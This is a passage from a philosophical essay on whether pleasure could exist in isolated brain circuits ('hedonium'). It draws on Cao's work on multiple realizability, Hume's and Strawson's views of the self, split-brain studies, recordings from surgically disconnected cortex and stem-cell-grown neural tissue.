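Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives more general reasons to think the brain's physical details matter. Neurons communicate in other ways besides firing. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads between cells and changes how they behave. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals, so nobody can neatly separate the brain's computing from its energy supply. A chip that copied only a neuron's firing would leave out much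 of what the neuron does.

Cao concludes that very few materials may be able to do what a brain does, even if function is all that matters. For instance, the brain's colour has no function, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. Cao asks whether other materials could have the brain's organisation, not whether they would be conscious. But if she is right, copying a pleasure circuit in full detail might require something very like living tissue.

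It is still unclear why these details should matter to pleasure once the rest of the brain is gone. Nitric oxide matters in a brain because it affects other cells, which matter because they affect still others. An engineer who removes everything around a circuit also removes the usual reason for treating some of its details as essential and others as incidental.

A defender can reply that some facts need no further reason. Chemists don't have to explain why water is H₂O rather than something else, and if pleasure is a certain local process, scientists only have to discover which one. This is a respectable view, although it gives up the functionalist idea that a state's role is what makes it pleasure. But in people who can say what they feel, the local process always runs alongside memory, attention and speech. Even if the process matched reports of pleasure perfectly, we couldn't tell from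 this whether it was the whole of the pleasure or only one part of it.

Isolating a circuit can also change its makeup and activity. Cao notes that neurons grown in dishes make unusual combinations of receptors, and that neurons in brain slices often oscillate in ways that scientists rarely see in living animals. To keep the circuit working normally, a builder would have to imitate its usual surroundings, as Zuboff's scientists did with their baths and cartridges. That would use some of the energy that isolating the circuit was supposed to save.

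### What makes many neurons one subject

A pleasure seems to belong to someone, but it is hard to say who would have it in a brain divided among billions of baths.

When the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume looked for a self within his own mind, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, pain and pleasure. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of these perceptions, and he thought each could exist without the others. This view suits hedonium well, because a pleasure removed from its bundle would still be a pleasure. But Hume's bundles are made of perceptions, not neurons, so his theory doesn't explain how billions of separate neural firings could add up to one pleasure.

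Galen Strawson thinks every experience has a subject, but the "thin" subject he describes exists only while the experience is going on. It needs none of the layers of self that people report losing on psychedelics. Each pleasure in a piece of hedonium would have its own subject, which might last for a fraction of a second. But a thin subject is still a single thing. If the neurons in the baths had one subject between them, something would have to unite them, and a shared timetable doesn't seem to be enough. A builder would therefore have to make a single experience first, and would then have its subject without adding anything else.

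Research on split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, suggests that unity may come in degrees. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients. They could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field, but they could indicate with either hand that something had appeared anywhere in it.

Emotional reactions may cross between the hemispheres more easily than pictures do. When Roger Sperry and colleagues flashed a nude picture to the right hemisphere alone, split-brain patients typically said that they had seen nothing, but some grinned or blushed. The hemispheres still share a brainstem, a bloodstream and a face, and any of these could have passed the reaction on. The patients therefore resemble Zuboff's brain with a few wires left more than his brain with cartridges. We can't tell from a blush whether they had one feeling of amusement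 in both hemispheres or a separate feeling in each.

### Brain tissue that is really cut off

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting most or all of the cortex on one side from the rest of the brain. They leave it in the skull with its blood supply, so it stays alive and keeps most of its internal wiring, but it has no way to sense or do anything. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues published recordings of electrical brain activity in ten awake children before and after this operation. After surgery the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep, while the other side of the brain showed normal waking activity. The slow waves were still present years later.

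Slow waves of this kind are typical of deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so the isolated cortex probably had little or no experience. The evidence is indirect, because researchers learned what the waves mean from people who could wake up and answer questions. The tissue had also been part of an epileptic brain. In Zuboff's story, cartridges keep each piece of brain firing as if it were still connected, but the recordings show that real cortex changes its activity when its connections are gone. It may need signals from the thalamus and brainstem to stay awake. Hedonium made from similar tissue might need a substitute for those signals to avoid something like permanent sleep.

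The recordings reveal less about pleasure than about consciousness in general. If Merker and Solms are right that feeling arises below the cortex, the surgeons isolated the wrong part of the brain for testing whether pleasure can exist alone. Nobody has made similar recordings from an isolated human hotspot.

Scientists can also build circuits from human cells without starting from a brain. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University grew four small pieces of tissue from stem cells and joined them. The pieces resembled sensory nerves, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, which form the main route by which signals of injury reach the brain. When the researchers applied a chemical that causes pain in people, activity spread along the whole chain. People who lack a particular sodium channel cannot feel pain. Removing the gene for that channel from the tissue disrupted the coordination between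 the four pieces.

On a simple local definition, this tissue might count as in pain, since it detects something harmful and passes the signal on. It also has human neurons with much of their fine detail. Pașca does not think it feels pain, because it lacks the further circuits that make such signals unpleasant. Researchers could try to grow the pleasant equivalent by joining a taste pathway to tissue like that of the ventral pallidum. They could then test whether opioids change its firing as they do in an intact brain, but the tissue would have no tongue or paws to show liking.

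Connecting the tissue to an animal would give it a body but make the result harder to interpret. In 2022 Pașca's group transplanted human cortical tissue into the brains of young rats, where it grew and formed connections. The researchers then trained the rats to lick for water when light activated the human cells. If a transplanted pleasure circuit made a rat lick its lips in the same way, the pleasure might equally be in the human tissue or in the rat.
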